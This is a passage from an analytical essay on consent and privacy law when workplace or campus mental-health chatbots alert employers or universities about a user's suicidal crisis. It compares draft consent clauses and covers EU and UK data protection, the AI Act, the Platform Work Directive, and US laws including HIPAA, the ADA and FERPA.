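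*Suicide risk assessment* describes Large and Ryan's proposal that clinicians override a suicidal patient's wishes only if the patient lacks capacity, however high the risk seems. On this view, a high risk score from a chatbot would never be enough to justify overriding a refusal. Not everyone would go that far when a life is at stake, but the vendor can often avoid the dilemma by calling an ambulance without telling the employer.

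The best solution is to ask the user twice whether the vendor may tell the sponsor about a crisis, once at sign-up and again during the crisis, before the vendor shares anything. If she agreed at sign-up but refuses during the crisis, the vendor should normally respect her refusal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a patient's refusal often counts even when she lacks the capacity to give valid consent. The exception would be a user who had deliberately asked the vendor to ignore a later refusal, in something like a self-binding directive.

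If a user refused crisis sharing earlier but now agrees to it, a clinician should talk to her before anyone calls the sponsor, because she may be agreeing in a panic. Her earlier answer matters most when she stops replying. If she agreed to an alert, the vendor can send one. If nobody ever asked her, the vendor might compare itself to a doctor who treats an unconscious patient without knowing the patient's wishes, but that comparison is weak if the vendor could easily have asked her beforehand.

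Earlier answers also go out of date. *Management of patients with an advance decision and suicidal behaviour*, a review of medical practice, recommends checking whether a patient's decision is authentic and has stayed the same. A vendor could ask users to confirm their choice every six months, or when they change jobs. More frequent prompts might lead people to click without reading.

### Three model clauses

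The simplest clause treats use as agreement: "By using this service, you agree that we may inform your institution if we detect an emergency." This wording is close to that of Wysa's policy, although Wysa also relies on legal grounds other than consent. Continuing to use the app after the company announces a policy change also counts as agreement to the change.

A separate opt-in could read: "If one of our clinicians thinks you may be about to end your life, may we give your name and phone number to the duty nurse in occupational health? If we can reach you, we will ask you again first. You can use the chatbot either way, and your employer will not see your answer." The third model lets the user choose the contact: "Whom should we call if we are worried about your safety? You can change this person at any time or leave the space blank."

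| Test | Agreement by use | Separate opt-in | User-chosen contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freely given | Only by giving up the chatbot can the user refuse | Yes, if the employer never sees the answer | Yes, unless the contact pressures the user |
| Reversible | No practical way to stop an alert | Yes, until the vendor calls the nurse | Yes, until the vendor calls the contact |
| Informed | Rarely, because few people read the policy | Mostly, though false alerts are hard to predict | Mostly, with the same difficulty |
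| Enthusiastic | No | Seldom | Often |
| Specific | No, "institution" could mean a manager | Yes | Yes |
| Capacity | Probably present at sign-up, but the user makes no real decision | Probably present at sign-up, uncertain in a crisis | Probably present at sign-up, uncertain in a crisis |

Naming the recipient of crisis alerts and putting the warning on the first screen could improve agreement by use. Users' consent would then be reasonably informed, and it might be valid for an employee with good alternatives. But people who wanted the chatbot without the alerts would still have to go without the chatbot, and they may include some of those who need it most.

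The separate opt-in depends on promises that the user can't check. Naming the nurse gives little protection if the nurse can tell the employee's manager, so the vendor's contract should also restrict what the nurse may pass on. The vendor should also leave both answers unselected and make "no" as easy to choose as "yes," because a participant in the study by Chowdhary and colleagues thought that even the improved consent screen was designed as if she would say yes.

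Most of the argument against consent does not apply when the user chooses the contact, because that person usually has no power over the user's job or degree. Human coaches at Wysa can already call "someone you trust" in an emergency. But a contact can become unsuitable. A user who named her husband two years ago may now be trying to leave him, and a call could put her in danger. The vendor should also ask the contact to agree in advance, since a friend might not want that responsibility or might be asleep when the call comes. Users with nobody to name could choose a vendor clinician or a crisis line instead, and they should be able to leave the space blank without losing access to the chatbot.

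## European and UK data protection law

In the European Union and the United Kingdom, a user's consent to crisis sharing may have no legal effect, even if it is sincere. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law since 2018, sets strict conditions for consent, and regulators doubt that employees are often free enough to give it. The UK kept almost the same law after leaving the EU. A sponsor that wants to know who is in crisis therefore usually needs a legal justification other than consent.

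Under the GDPR, any organization that uses health data must satisfy both Article 6 and Article 9. Article 6 requires a lawful basis for using any personal data. The six bases include consent, a legal obligation, vital interests (in practice, saving a life) and legitimate interests. Article 9 bans the use of special category data, such as health data, unless one of ten further conditions applies. In *ZQ v Medizinischer Dienst* (2023), a dispute over a medical report on a German employee, the EU's Court of Justice confirmed that meeting an Article 9 condition does not remove the need for an Article 6 basis.

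A crisis alert is health data even when it is wrong. In *Meta Platforms v Bundeskartellamt* (2023), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Article 9 of the GDPR applies whether or not the sensitive information is correct. An employee whom the software wrongly flagged over a song lyric therefore has the same protection as one who is suicidal.

The contract affects who needs a lawful basis and a condition for processing health data. If the vendor is a controller, it needs both to send the employer an alert, and the employer needs its own to receive and keep it. If the vendor is only a processor, the employer is, in law, collecting health data from its own staff through a contractor. An employer that insists on alerts in the contract has helped to decide why and how the data are used, so it can hardly claim that the alerts are the vendor's responsibility alone.

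### Why employees' consent rarely counts

Consent under the GDPR must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous. Consent to the use of health data must also be explicit, for example through a signed statement or a clear "yes" on an online form. The main obstacle is the requirement that consent be freely given. Recital 43, part of the GDPR's preamble, warns against relying on consent where there is a clear imbalance between the person and the organization, and gives public authorities as its example. The EDPB's *Guidelines 05/2020 on consent under Regulation 2016/679* (2020) apply the same reasoning to employers, because employees are unlikely to be able to refuse without "the fear or real risk of detrimental effects." The EDPB therefore thinks consent cannot be the legal basis for most uses of data at work.

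The EDPB accepts that fear of a penalty can undermine consent even if the penalty doesn't exist, though this is debatable in ethics. The EDPB replaced the Article 29 Working Party, a group of EU privacy regulators, in 2018. The Working Party's Opinion 2/2017 on data processing at work was just as strict, accepting employees' consent only in exceptional cases where "no consequences at all" followed from agreeing or refusing.

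Under Article 7, regulators judging whether consent is free look closely at whether someone had to agree to an unnecessary use of data to get a service. The EDPB's example is a photo-editing app that won't work unless users agree to location tracking and targeted advertising, neither of which it needs to edit photos. A chatbot does not need to email human resources to teach breathing exercises, so a clause that treats use of the chatbot as agreement to such emails would probably fail for the same reason. Withdrawing consent must also be as easy as giving it, according to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026). A user who agreed with one tap should not have to write to a data protection officer to withdraw consent.

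Regulators accept consent at work when employees can refuse without adverse consequences. In one of the EDPB's examples, a film crew is coming to an office and the employer asks the people who sit there for consent to appear in the background. Anyone who refuses gets an equivalent desk elsewhere for the day. The closest parallel is a chatbot that works identically with crisis alerts switched off. However, declining crisis alerts might make a manager wonder why, whereas declining to be filmed reveals nothing about a person.

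The warning about public authorities applies directly to public universities. The EDPB nevertheless accepts that a public school can ask students for consent to print their photographs, as long as those who refuse lose no education or services. A university could rely on the same reasoning for an optional crisis contact, but hardly for consent that students must give to use the chatbot.

An employer that chooses the wrong legal basis for processing data can be fined even if another basis would have worked. Blake Morgan's *€150,000 GDPR fine for wrongly using consent* describes a Greek decision against an employer that had relied on its staff's consent. The regulator pointed to other bases the employer should have considered, such as the employment contract and legal obligations. The IAPP's *Consent as legal basis for EU and U.K. employment* notes that employers can often use health data only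 if the employee volunteered it, and need separate consent to use it for anything else. Confiding in a chatbot is very different from volunteering information to an employer.

The Working Party considered it unlawful for employers to track workers' health through wearable devices, even if an outside company collected the data and gave the employer only group statistics. It thought that even an employer with more than a thousand staff could still pick out individuals with particular conditions. By this reasoning, the aggregate reports that many chatbot vendors provide would also be legally doubtful.

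The comparison is inexact, because a chatbot user chooses what to type and the opinion mainly interprets the law that preceded the GDPR. If a report is truly anonymous, the GDPR doesn't apply to it, but the vendor still needs a legal basis for producing it from users' conversations. The Working Party accepted a simpler arrangement, in which an employer gives staff fitness trackers as a gift and never sees the data.

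### Justifications other than consent

Article 9 lets an employer use health data when necessary to meet a duty under employment law, provided that national law authorizes this and protects the employee. Health and safety law is the most likely source of such a duty. The UK regulator, the ICO, gives the example of a worker who shows signs of a mental health emergency while operating machinery. The employer can call the emergency services and share what it knows, because staying silent would endanger the worker and others nearby. The danger in this example is immediate and arises at work. An employer has no comparable duty to discover that an accountant has suicidal thoughts at home, so employment law would seldom justify a permanent alert system. The employer and vendor also cannot create the necessary legal obligation by writing one into their contract.

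Another condition covers health care and occupational medicine, but only if the person responsible for the data has a professional or similar legal duty of secrecy. It fits a vendor's psychologist who reads a flagged conversation and calls the user, or a therapist who learns that her own client is in danger. A human resources manager's promise to be discreet does not meet the secrecy requirement.

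It is less clear whether the condition covers a chatbot that no clinician supervises. The vendor may need the user's explicit consent just to hold the conversation. That consent can be valid because the vendor has no power over her job. Regulators would be much more skeptical if she also had to let the vendor share information with her employer.

A suicide alert can rely on the vital interests exception in Article 9 only if the person is "physically or legally incapable of giving consent." Someone who has taken an overdose and stopped replying clearly qualifies. Someone who is desperate but still typing is harder to classify, because she isn't physically incapable, and whether she is legally incapable depends on national law and on an assessment that software can't make.

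If an employee is capable of deciding and refuses to let the vendor tell anyone, the vendor cannot rely on vital interests under Article 9 to override her refusal. The vendor may still have other grounds for calling an ambulance, such as a clinician's duty of care, but those grounds do not automatically extend to calling her employer.

Legitimate interests is the most flexible basis. An organization must identify a good reason for using the data, show that it needs the data for that purpose, and weigh its reason against the person's rights. The Working Party added that employers should choose the least intrusive method. But this basis satisfies only Article 6. An employer that relies on its legitimate interest in keeping staff safe must also meet a condition in Article 9, which has no equivalent of legitimate interests.

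Universities have fewer options than employers when the user is a student, because the employment-law condition doesn't normally apply. They can rely mainly on the conditions for health care, vital interests and explicit consent, and on any safeguarding rules in national law.

### Impact assessments and works councils

An organization must carry out a data protection impact assessment before any processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. A system that scans employees' conversations for signs of suicide would almost certainly need one. In the assessment, the organization describes the system, examines whether each part is necessary, and sets out the risks and how to reduce them. If serious risks remain, it must consult the regulator before processing begins.

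An honest assessment would have to include false alerts, which made up about half of all alerts in the earlier example of 1,000 employees. The employer would also have to answer one of the harder questions in the assessment, which is why human resources needs the name of every flagged employee when a clinician could call the same people and tell the employer nothing.

Article 88 of the GDPR lets EU countries adopt more specific rules for employees' personal data, by law or by collective agreement, so requirements can differ between countries. In 2023, in a dispute over livestreamed school lessons in the German state of Hesse, the Court of Justice held that a national rule that merely repeats the GDPR does not qualify under Article 88. The ruling cast doubt on a central provision of Germany's federal data protection law, which was worded almost identically to the Hesse law.

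In some countries employees also have a collective say. The Working Party notes that an employer may need the approval of a works council, a body that staff elect to represent them, before it adopts a monitoring policy. It recommends involving a representative group of employees even where the law doesn't require it. In Germany, an employer needs the works council's agreement to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts apply this rule to any technology capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides can't agree, a conciliation committee decides.

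A 2024 decision by the Hamburg labor court shows one limit of this power. A works council tried to stop an employer from letting staff use ChatGPT through their private accounts. The court refused because the employer couldn't see what employees did in those accounts. By the same reasoning, a works council would have a strong claim to veto a chatbot that sends employees' names to the employer, but a weaker one if the chatbot sends the employer no information.

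### The UK regulator's advice on emergencies

British employers have unusually direct guidance on sharing information when a worker is in crisis. The ICO's *Information Sharing in Mental Health Emergencies at Work* (2024) defines such an emergency as a situation where the employer believes that someone's mental health puts them or others at risk of serious harm. The employer should then promptly give emergency services or health professionals whatever information is necessary and proportionate. The ICO assures employers that they "will not get in trouble" for doing so.

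The employer may also contact the worker's next of kin or emergency contact, but should consider how much to tell them. In one example, a manager finds a worker harming herself at work. The manager gives the emergency services the full details, then tells the emergency contact only that there are serious concerns and which services to call. The ICO suggests that employers let workers name a separate contact for mental health emergencies, because the person a worker would want called after a car accident may be someone they would not want called about their mental health.

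The ICO's guidance on vital interests is, as written, stricter than the GDPR. It says that an employer cannot use this basis if the worker is capable of giving consent, and it applies this rule to both Article 6 and Article 9, though only Article 9 mentions incapacity. In one of the ICO's examples, a worker tells a manager that he intends to act on suicidal thoughts, and the manager relies on vital interests to call the emergency services. This is hard to reconcile with the rule, because the worker can evidently hold a conversation and the ICO doesn't explain why he could not consent. It may assume that a person about to end his life is in no state to decide. In a separate example, a worker who puts himself and colleagues at risk refuses help, and the manager relies on legitimate interests.

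Employers must also tell workers in advance that they may share workers' information in an emergency. They should tell existing staff as soon as possible, and new staff within a month of obtaining their information. The ICO expects employers to write a policy, train staff and include emergencies in their impact assessment. An employer that has done none of this may still call an ambulance.

The ICO's *Sharing personal data in an emergency* responds to universities that hesitated to share information about students and blamed data protection. The ICO says staff should do whatever is necessary and proportionate to protect someone's life, and that it does not seek to punish those who act in good faith. It also recommends that universities have agreements with the health and wellbeing organizations they regularly share data with, which could include a chatbot vendor.

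### When the vendor tells the employer

All of this advice is for an employer that already knows about a crisis and wants to get help. A vendor that tells the employer about a crisis is instead disclosing it to the party with power over the user's job. The ICO's assurance doesn't cover that disclosure. Its recommended recipients don't include employers because the advice is written for them.

The same principles apply, and necessity is the hardest to satisfy. Telling the employer is seldom necessary when a user is in danger at home, because others can help sooner. If the user is on shift beside a conveyor belt, a supervisor may reach him before anyone else can, and a short message with his location could be necessary and proportionate. The vendor still wouldn't need to send the conversation.

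The ICO's general guidance, *When can we share workers' health information?*, says that a duty of confidence, as well as data protection law, may restrict what employers share, particularly where workers expect confidentiality. A vendor that advertises a confidential service has encouraged that expectation. The guidance also advises against relying on consent for most sharing, and against telling colleagues about a worker's health unless those colleagues need to know for their jobs.

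An employer that receives an alert must normally tell the employee, within a month at most, that it holds the information and where it came from. An American-style system that emails staff about a student's crisis and deliberately does not tell the student would be difficult to run lawfully in Britain or the EU. The employer also may not keep an alert it received for safety reasons and use it later in promotion decisions.

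### What the 2025 Act changed

The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 created a new lawful basis, "recognised legitimate interests," for a short list of purposes that includes responding to emergencies and safeguarding vulnerable people. An organization that relies on it doesn't have to weigh its purpose against the person's rights, so the Act might at first seem to make these alerts easier. The data protection provisions are now in force, according to a notice on the ICO's *Employment practices and data protection* (2023).

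The legal definitions are narrower than the labels suggest. "Emergency" is defined as in civil contingencies law, which covers events that threaten serious damage across the country or a region, such as a major flood, so it does not include one employee's crisis. Safeguarding fits better, but it covers adults only if the organization has reasonable cause to suspect that they need care and support, are at risk of harm, and cannot protect themselves because of those needs. Some people in a suicidal crisis meet that description, but an exhausted accountant who made a dark joke does not, and neither do many people with passive suicidal thoughts.

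The new basis also satisfies only Article 6, so the organization still needs a separate condition for using health data. The UK already had one for safeguarding adults at risk, but it applies without consent only in limited circumstances, for example if the person can't consent or if asking would undermine the protection. The Act therefore saves a vendor some paperwork when it calls social services about a vulnerable user, but gives it little new support for calling an employer. The ICO's emergency guidance predates the Act and doesn't cover the new basis.

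### The AI Act's ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act also bans AI systems used "to infer emotions of a natural person" in workplaces and educational institutions, as Wiggin quotes it, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the European Commission approved guidelines on it two days later, according to Global Workplace Law and Policy's *The prohibition of AI emotion recognition technologies in the workplace* (2025).

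The Commission reads those words as applying only to biometric data, which come from the body or from physical behavior, although read literally they would also cover a chatbot that infers from a message that an employee is sad. Under its guidelines, the ban does not cover systems that infer emotions from written text, as CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices Part II* reports, but it does cover a call center's use of voice recognition to track its employees' anger. The ban also covers systems that infer emotions from keystrokes, according to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*.

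A small change in design can therefore decide whether a wellbeing chatbot is legal. Suppose an employee says "I'm fine" aloud. The ban probably doesn't cover software that transcribes her words and analyzes only the text. It probably does cover software that infers depression from her flat voice, or an app that infers it from how slowly she types rather than from what she types.

The medical exception may not protect the vendor, because the Commission interprets it narrowly. Its guidelines give an AI system meant to detect burnout or depression at work as an example of what remains banned. A certified medical device that a clinician uses for treatment has a better claim to the exception. The guidelines are not binding, which leaves room for argument in both directions. A court could decide that the ban covers text after all, and it might also have to decide whether an employer-provided app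 is still part of the "workplace" when an employee uses it at home.

The AI Act's ban therefore probably does little to restrict ordinary text chatbots. An employee whose typed messages trigger an alert to her employer has to rely on the GDPR for protection.

### Stricter rules for platform workers

Couriers, drivers and others who find work through apps should soon have stronger protection. Article 7 of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2831* (2024), known as the Platform Work Directive, bars platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about private conversations or "any personal data on the emotional or psychological state" of a worker.

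This rule has no biometric limit, so it can reach typed messages. Taylor Wessing's *EU Platform Work Directive* (2025) notes that the directive covers automated systems more broadly than the AI Act does. The firm's earlier briefing (Taylor Wessing, 2024) describes the ban as absolute, even if the worker consents. A delivery company that gave its couriers a chatbot might argue that the chatbot supports them and doesn't monitor them. That argument would be plausible if the company received no information from the chatbot, but much weaker if the chatbot reported couriers in crisis to the company, which also assigns their deliveries.

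Most platform workers can't yet use the rule. EU countries had until December 2, 2026 to write the directive into national law, and all but four missed the deadline, according to *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law* (Stawiska, 2026). A day earlier, *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) had counted Italy, Slovakia and Estonia among the countries with laws in place. *Employees without Employers* (Bronowicka and Kocher, 2026) reports that the upper house of Germany's parliament was still asking the government for a draft bill this autumn. Until a country passes its own law, a courier there generally can't enforce the directive against a private platform.

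### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The GDPR may change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would have made it easier for an organization to treat data as non-personal if it couldn't identify the people concerned. Vendors that replace names with random codes stood to benefit. White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the member states rejected the new definition when they agreed their negotiating position in October 2026.

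A leaked draft of the EU's Digital Omnibus would have limited special category data to information that directly reveals something sensitive. That could have removed the extra protection from a risk score, which software infers from messages that may never mention illness. The Commission dropped the idea before publishing the proposal, according to Mondaq's *EU Digital Omnibus proposals to reform data and AI laws*.

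According to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* (2026), the member states support letting companies use some sensitive data to develop and operate AI systems, with added safeguards. This could help a vendor improve its crisis detector, but it wouldn't obviously help the vendor tell an employer what the detector found. Negotiations with the European Parliament can't begin until the Parliament agrees its own position, so the existing rules apply for now.

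### A German employer that wants names

Suppose a company near Stuttgart with 1,000 employees and a works council buys a text chatbot. It asks the vendor to email human resources the name of anyone whose messages suggest a risk of suicide. The company wants to prevent another suicide, because an employee killed himself last year and nobody at work had known he was struggling.

The company's lawyers might first rely on the employee's consent, which German law doesn't rule out. Under Section 26 of the Federal Data Protection Act, whether consent is free depends partly on how dependent the employee is and the circumstances in which he agreed. Consent is more likely to be free if it benefits him or if he and the employer want the same thing. The company could argue that both want him to stay alive. But he may want help without human resources knowing, and a clinician could provide it.

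A clause that treats using the chatbot as agreement would almost certainly not count as valid consent. A separate opt-in is more likely to be valid if the chatbot works the same way for people who refuse and the company never sees who refused. An organization that relies on consent must be able to prove it, but the vendor could keep the record and disclose it only when it sends an alert or when a regulator asks.

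Without consent, the company could rely on its duties as an employer. Section 26 also lets employers use health data when employment law makes it necessary, unless the employee's interest in privacy prevails. German employers must protect staff from dangers at work and assess the psychological strain of their jobs. But the company can study that strain with an anonymous survey and reduce overtime without knowing who is suicidal. It would have a much stronger case for needing an alert about someone who is operating a press at that moment.

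The company doctor is a more suitable recipient of alerts than human resources. She has a duty of medical secrecy, and the health care condition in Article 9 could cover an alert to her if it forms part of actual care. Under section 203 of the German Criminal Code, a doctor or professional psychologist who reveals a patient's secret without authority can go to prison for up to a year. If a vendor's psychologists check each alert, they would therefore risk prosecution whenever they forwarded a name to human resources without the patient's permission. They could defend themselves if they had no other way to avert a serious danger, but normally they could have called an ambulance instead.

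The works council could also block the plan, since a system that reports on named employees can monitor their behavior. But its agreement wouldn't be enough to make the plan lawful. In 2024 the Court of Justice ruled in the case of a German company that had loaded employees' data into the personnel software Workday under an agreement with its works council. The court held that such agreements must meet the GDPR's ordinary standards and that judges can review them fully.

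Routine emails to human resources would therefore very probably be unlawful. The company could instead have the vendor's psychologists contact the user, call emergency services if his life is in danger, and involve the company doctor only if he has agreed. The vendor could alert the site's first-aiders when someone is in immediate danger on the premises, and warn security if a user threatens a colleague.

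If the company went ahead with its original plan, the regulator could fine it up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The employee might get much less. Germany's Federal Labor Court eventually awarded €200 to the employee in the Workday case, which did not involve health data.

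## United States law for employees and students

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR. Federal law protects some health information, depending on who holds it and why, and state laws fill a few of the gaps. Protection for the same statement can therefore range from strong to almost none across chatbots.

Suppose someone types to a chatbot, "I have been thinking about ending my life." The chatbot could belong to an employer's health plan, an EAP, a wellness program the employer buys separately, or the user's university. The user may not know which, because the screen can look the same in every case.

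### A tool inside a group health plan

HIPAA binds health plans, most health care providers, and the contractors that handle patients' information for them, but not employers in their role as employers. According to *HIPAA Privacy and Security and Workplace Wellness Programs*, guidance from the US Department of Health and Human Services, HIPAA covers a wellness program if the employer offers it as part of a group health plan. An employee's messages to an AI tool in such a program are protected health information. Plans with fewer than 50 participants are exempt if the employer administers them itself.

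The plan and the employer are legally separate, even though the employer pays for the plan. If the employer plays no part in running the plan, the plan can generally give it only enrollment information and claims summaries without names. If the employer helps run the plan, its benefits staff may see the information they need for that work. The employer must first amend the plan documents, let only those staff see the information, and certify that it will not use the information for employment decisions. The rule itself, HHS's *Uses and disclosures* (2018), also prohibits the plan from giving the employer information for that purpose. Telling human resources that a named employee is suicidal has little to do with running a health plan, so the vendor would need the employee's written authorization or an exception.

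The most relevant exception is for serious threats. Under the rule as reproduced in Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, a plan or provider may disclose information if it believes in good faith that doing so is necessary to prevent or lessen "a serious and imminent threat" to someone's health or safety. The recipient must be reasonably able to help. HHS gives the police, relatives and the target of the threat as examples of such recipients, and elsewhere adds school administrators and campus police. It does not mention employers there, but an employer could qualify if the danger is at work.

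An employee who writes "I have been thinking about ending my life" describes a serious threat that may not be imminent. A clinician who asks a few questions and learns that the employee has brought pills to the office would have a much stronger reason to call the first-aiders there. HHS promises in *What constitutes a "serious and imminent" threat* not to second-guess a health professional's good-faith judgment about whether a threat meets that standard. That promise does not obviously extend to a classifier, which has no professional judgment. A vendor that wants to rely on the exception should have a clinician read the message before anyone calls the employer.

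The exception permits disclosure but doesn't require it, and the disclosure must also comply with other laws and professional ethics. HIPAA gives extra protection to psychotherapy notes, which a therapist keeps separate from the rest of the patient's file, but a chatbot transcript would rarely qualify. An employee whose information is wrongly disclosed can complain to HHS but can't sue under HIPAA.

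Lyra Health's policy leaves it unclear whether HIPAA protects messages to its chatbot, Lyra AI. Lyra refers Americans who receive clinical services to a separate HIPAA notice, but Lyra AI comes with coaching, and the policy treats coaches and clinicians as different kinds of provider.

### A tool inside an EAP

HIPAA also often applies to EAPs, because a program that provides medical care to employees can itself be a group health plan, and counseling can count as medical care. The law firm Fox Rothschild concludes in *Beware* that most EAPs are subject to HIPAA. An EAP that only gives callers the phone numbers of outside therapists has a better argument that HIPAA does not apply to it.

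The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA), the main federal law against disability discrimination, normally bars employers with 15 or more staff from asking employees about their medical conditions unless the question is job-related and the business needs the answer. Counselors in employee assistance programs can ask more freely. An informal letter from staff at the EEOC (2007), the federal agency that enforces the ADA at work, says these counselors must not act on the employer's behalf, must shield what employees reveal from decision makers, and must have no power over employment decisions.

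The letter, which is not an official opinion of the agency, also implies that if an EAP meets these conditions, the ADA probably doesn't govern what it tells the employer. The employee then has to rely on whatever legal and ethical duties bind the counselor. A chatbot has no such duties of its own, unlike a licensed psychologist who reads the message.

A contract that requires the vendor to notify the sponsor could also undermine the EAP's independence. A vendor that has agreed to give human resources the names of people in crisis is not keeping what they reveal from decision makers. A court could then conclude that the chatbot asks its questions on the employer's behalf, in which case the ADA's limits would apply after all.

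Some employers build more separation into the EAP than the EEOC letter describes. The Department of Justice's *HR Order DOJ 1200.4* bars the department's EAP counselors from supervising, or working directly under, the person mainly responsible for fitness-for-duty services.

Employers also take a legal risk if they force employees to use an EAP. Gironda, in *A Cautionary Tale for Employers*, draws this lesson from *EEOC v. Weis Supermarkets*, which concerned the ADA's rules on medical testing. An employer that receives an alert can offer the employee counseling but should be wary of requiring it.

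### A stand-alone wellness app

If the employer buys the chatbot directly rather than through a health plan, HIPAA doesn't protect the health information the employer collects through it. HIPAA could still cover the vendor if it is itself a health care provider, but a vendor whose app offers only coaching or exercises often isn't one.

Under the ADA, employers may always ask about general well-being but usually may not ask questions likely to reveal a disability, according to EEOC's *Questions and Answers*. An employer can probably ask "How was your week?" but probably can't ask the PHQ-9 question about thoughts of death or self-harm, unless it is part of a voluntary health program.

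The EEOC regulation *Medical examinations and inquiries specifically permitted* (2024) sets the conditions an employee health program must meet to count as voluntary. The employer may not require employees to take part, punish those who refuse, or deny them health coverage. If the program includes medical questions, the employer must give employees a notice they are likely to understand, explaining what information will be collected, why, and who will receive it.

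Under the same regulation, the employer may generally receive only group information that is unlikely to identify anyone. Supervisors may be told about necessary work restrictions or accommodations, and first-aid and safety staff may be told, when appropriate, about a disability that might require emergency treatment. An alert to the site nurse could fit the emergency exception, but an email to the employee's manager about suicidal thoughts would not.

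The regulation also restricts bundled consent, much as the GDPR does. An employer may not require employees to give up their confidentiality or agree to the disclosure of their medical information as a condition of joining a wellness program, except for disclosures that the regulation already permits for specific program activities. A clause such as "By using this service, you agree that we may inform your institution" is therefore probably unlawful when the institution is an employer and the chatbot asks medical questions.

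The ADA's confidentiality duty has a gap, however, for information that an employee volunteers. In *EEOC v. Thrivent Financial* (2012), an employer asked an absent worker what was going on, and he replied that he had migraines. A federal appeals court held that the duty did not cover his answer because the employer had not made a medical inquiry. By the same reasoning, "I have been thinking about ending my life" might be confidential if an employee typed it in answer to a PHQ-9 question, but not if the chatbot had only asked about her week. She could argue that the whole program is a health program, whatever the chatbot asked first. That seems the better reading, but a court could disagree.

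The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against a vendor that engages in unfair or deceptive business practices. Its best-known mental health case is against BetterHelp, an online counseling service that had promised to keep clients' health data private. The FTC alleged that BetterHelp gave clients' email addresses, IP addresses and answers to health questionnaires to companies including Facebook and Snapchat for advertising. The final 2023 order required BetterHelp to pay $7.8 million, banned it from sharing health data for advertising, and required it to get express consent before disclosing personal information to certain third parties for any purpose.

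The order binds only BetterHelp, and the case rested largely on broken promises. A vendor that advertises a "confidential" chatbot and then emails the user's employer might face a similar charge. A vendor that prominently warns users it may do this would be much harder to accuse of deception, though the FTC could still argue that the practice was unfair.

Health apps outside HIPAA may also have to comply with the Federal Trade Commission's *Health Breach Notification Rule* (2024). Carlton Fields' *4 Tips for Health Tech Apps* points out that the rule's definition of health services expressly includes apps that track mental health. To be covered, an app must also be able to draw information from more than one source. The FTC's example is a blood sugar app that takes readings from the user and dates from the phone's calendar. A chatbot that combines conversations with data from a phone or an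 employer could meet this test, while one that stores only what the user types might not.

Under this rule, a vendor that sends the message to the employer without the user's authorization has caused a breach, even if no hacker was involved. The vendor must tell the user within 60 days and must also notify the FTC. The FTC has long held that a disclosure buried in a lengthy privacy policy does not give users a "meaningful choice" about sharing.

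In the first two cases under the rule, GoodRx, which sells discounts on prescription drugs, paid a $1.5 million penalty, and the company behind the fertility app Premom paid $100,000. Both, like BetterHelp, had shared data with advertising or analytics companies, so these cases only indirectly support someone whose chatbot has alerted an employer.

### A campus chatbot

A student who types the same message has the weakest federal protection against the university. The main law is the Family Educational Rights and Privacy Act (FERPA), which covers education records at institutions that receive federal education funding. An education record is any record that directly relates to a student and is maintained by the institution or someone acting for it. A chatbot conversation linked to a university login will usually qualify if the vendor keeps it for the university.

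FERPA mainly stops a university from giving records to outsiders. Staff with a "legitimate educational interest" may see them without the student's consent, and the university sets the criteria for that interest. A vendor can also count as a school official if it does work the university would otherwise do and the university controls how it uses the records. A vendor could therefore often lawfully pass the message to the dean of students, even without an emergency. HIPAA wouldn't prevent this, because it excludes records that FERPA covers.

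UC San Diego (2024) applies this division to Willo, a self-care app it developed for its students. The university is the controller, and students log in with their campus credentials. FERPA governs students' data, while a California law on state agencies' records governs everyone else's. The privacy policy allows disclosure to third parties to protect health and safety. Willo uses AI to personalize its content and isn't simply a chatbot, but a campus chatbot could have the same arrangement.

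FERPA does not count treatment records as education records if a doctor, psychologist or similar professional makes or keeps them, uses them only for treatment, and shares them only with others who provide that treatment. A chatbot is not a professional, so a transcript that no clinician uses probably doesn't qualify as a treatment record. It might qualify if a campus counselor reviews it as part of a student's therapy, but it would become an ordinary education record once the counselor sent it to the dean.

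In a health or safety emergency, a university may also tell outsiders, including parents and police, whatever they need to know to protect the student or others. It must identify an "articulable and significant threat" and record both the threat and whom it told. The US Department of Education will not override the university's decision if the university had a rational basis for it at the time.

This is a sensible rule for a university that has to act quickly. But students have little remedy if the university gets it wrong, since the Supreme Court held in *Gonzaga University v. Doe* (2002) that they can't sue under FERPA. They can complain to the Department of Education, whose ultimate sanction is to withdraw federal funding. The FTC can pursue a commercial vendor for unfair or deceptive data practices, but it generally can't pursue nonprofit or state universities for them.

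| Arrangement | Main federal rules | Can the vendor give the sponsor the user's name? | Where to complain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group health plan | HIPAA, plus the ADA for the employer | Seldom, without written authorization or a serious and imminent threat that the employer could help avert | HHS, or the EEOC about the employer |
| EAP | Usually HIPAA, plus the counselor's professional duties | As for a health plan if HIPAA applies, otherwise it depends on those duties and state law | HHS, a licensing board, or the EEOC |
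| Stand-alone wellness app | The ADA for the employer, FTC rules for the vendor | Not as a condition of use if the chatbot asks medical questions, though first-aid staff may be told in some cases | The EEOC or the FTC |
| Campus chatbot | FERPA, plus disability law for the university | Often, if the university decides that the recipient has a legitimate interest | The Department of Education |

### What an employer may do after an alert

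Once an employer has an alert, lawful or not, the ADA limits its response. The EEOC advises employers who receive medical information about an employee from someone else to check first whether it is reliable, considering how well the source knows the employee, how the source learned of the condition, and how serious the condition is. A classifier's alert is not very reliable by these criteria because it doesn't come from someone who knows the employee, and many such alerts may be false. An alert that a clinician has confirmed deserves more weight.

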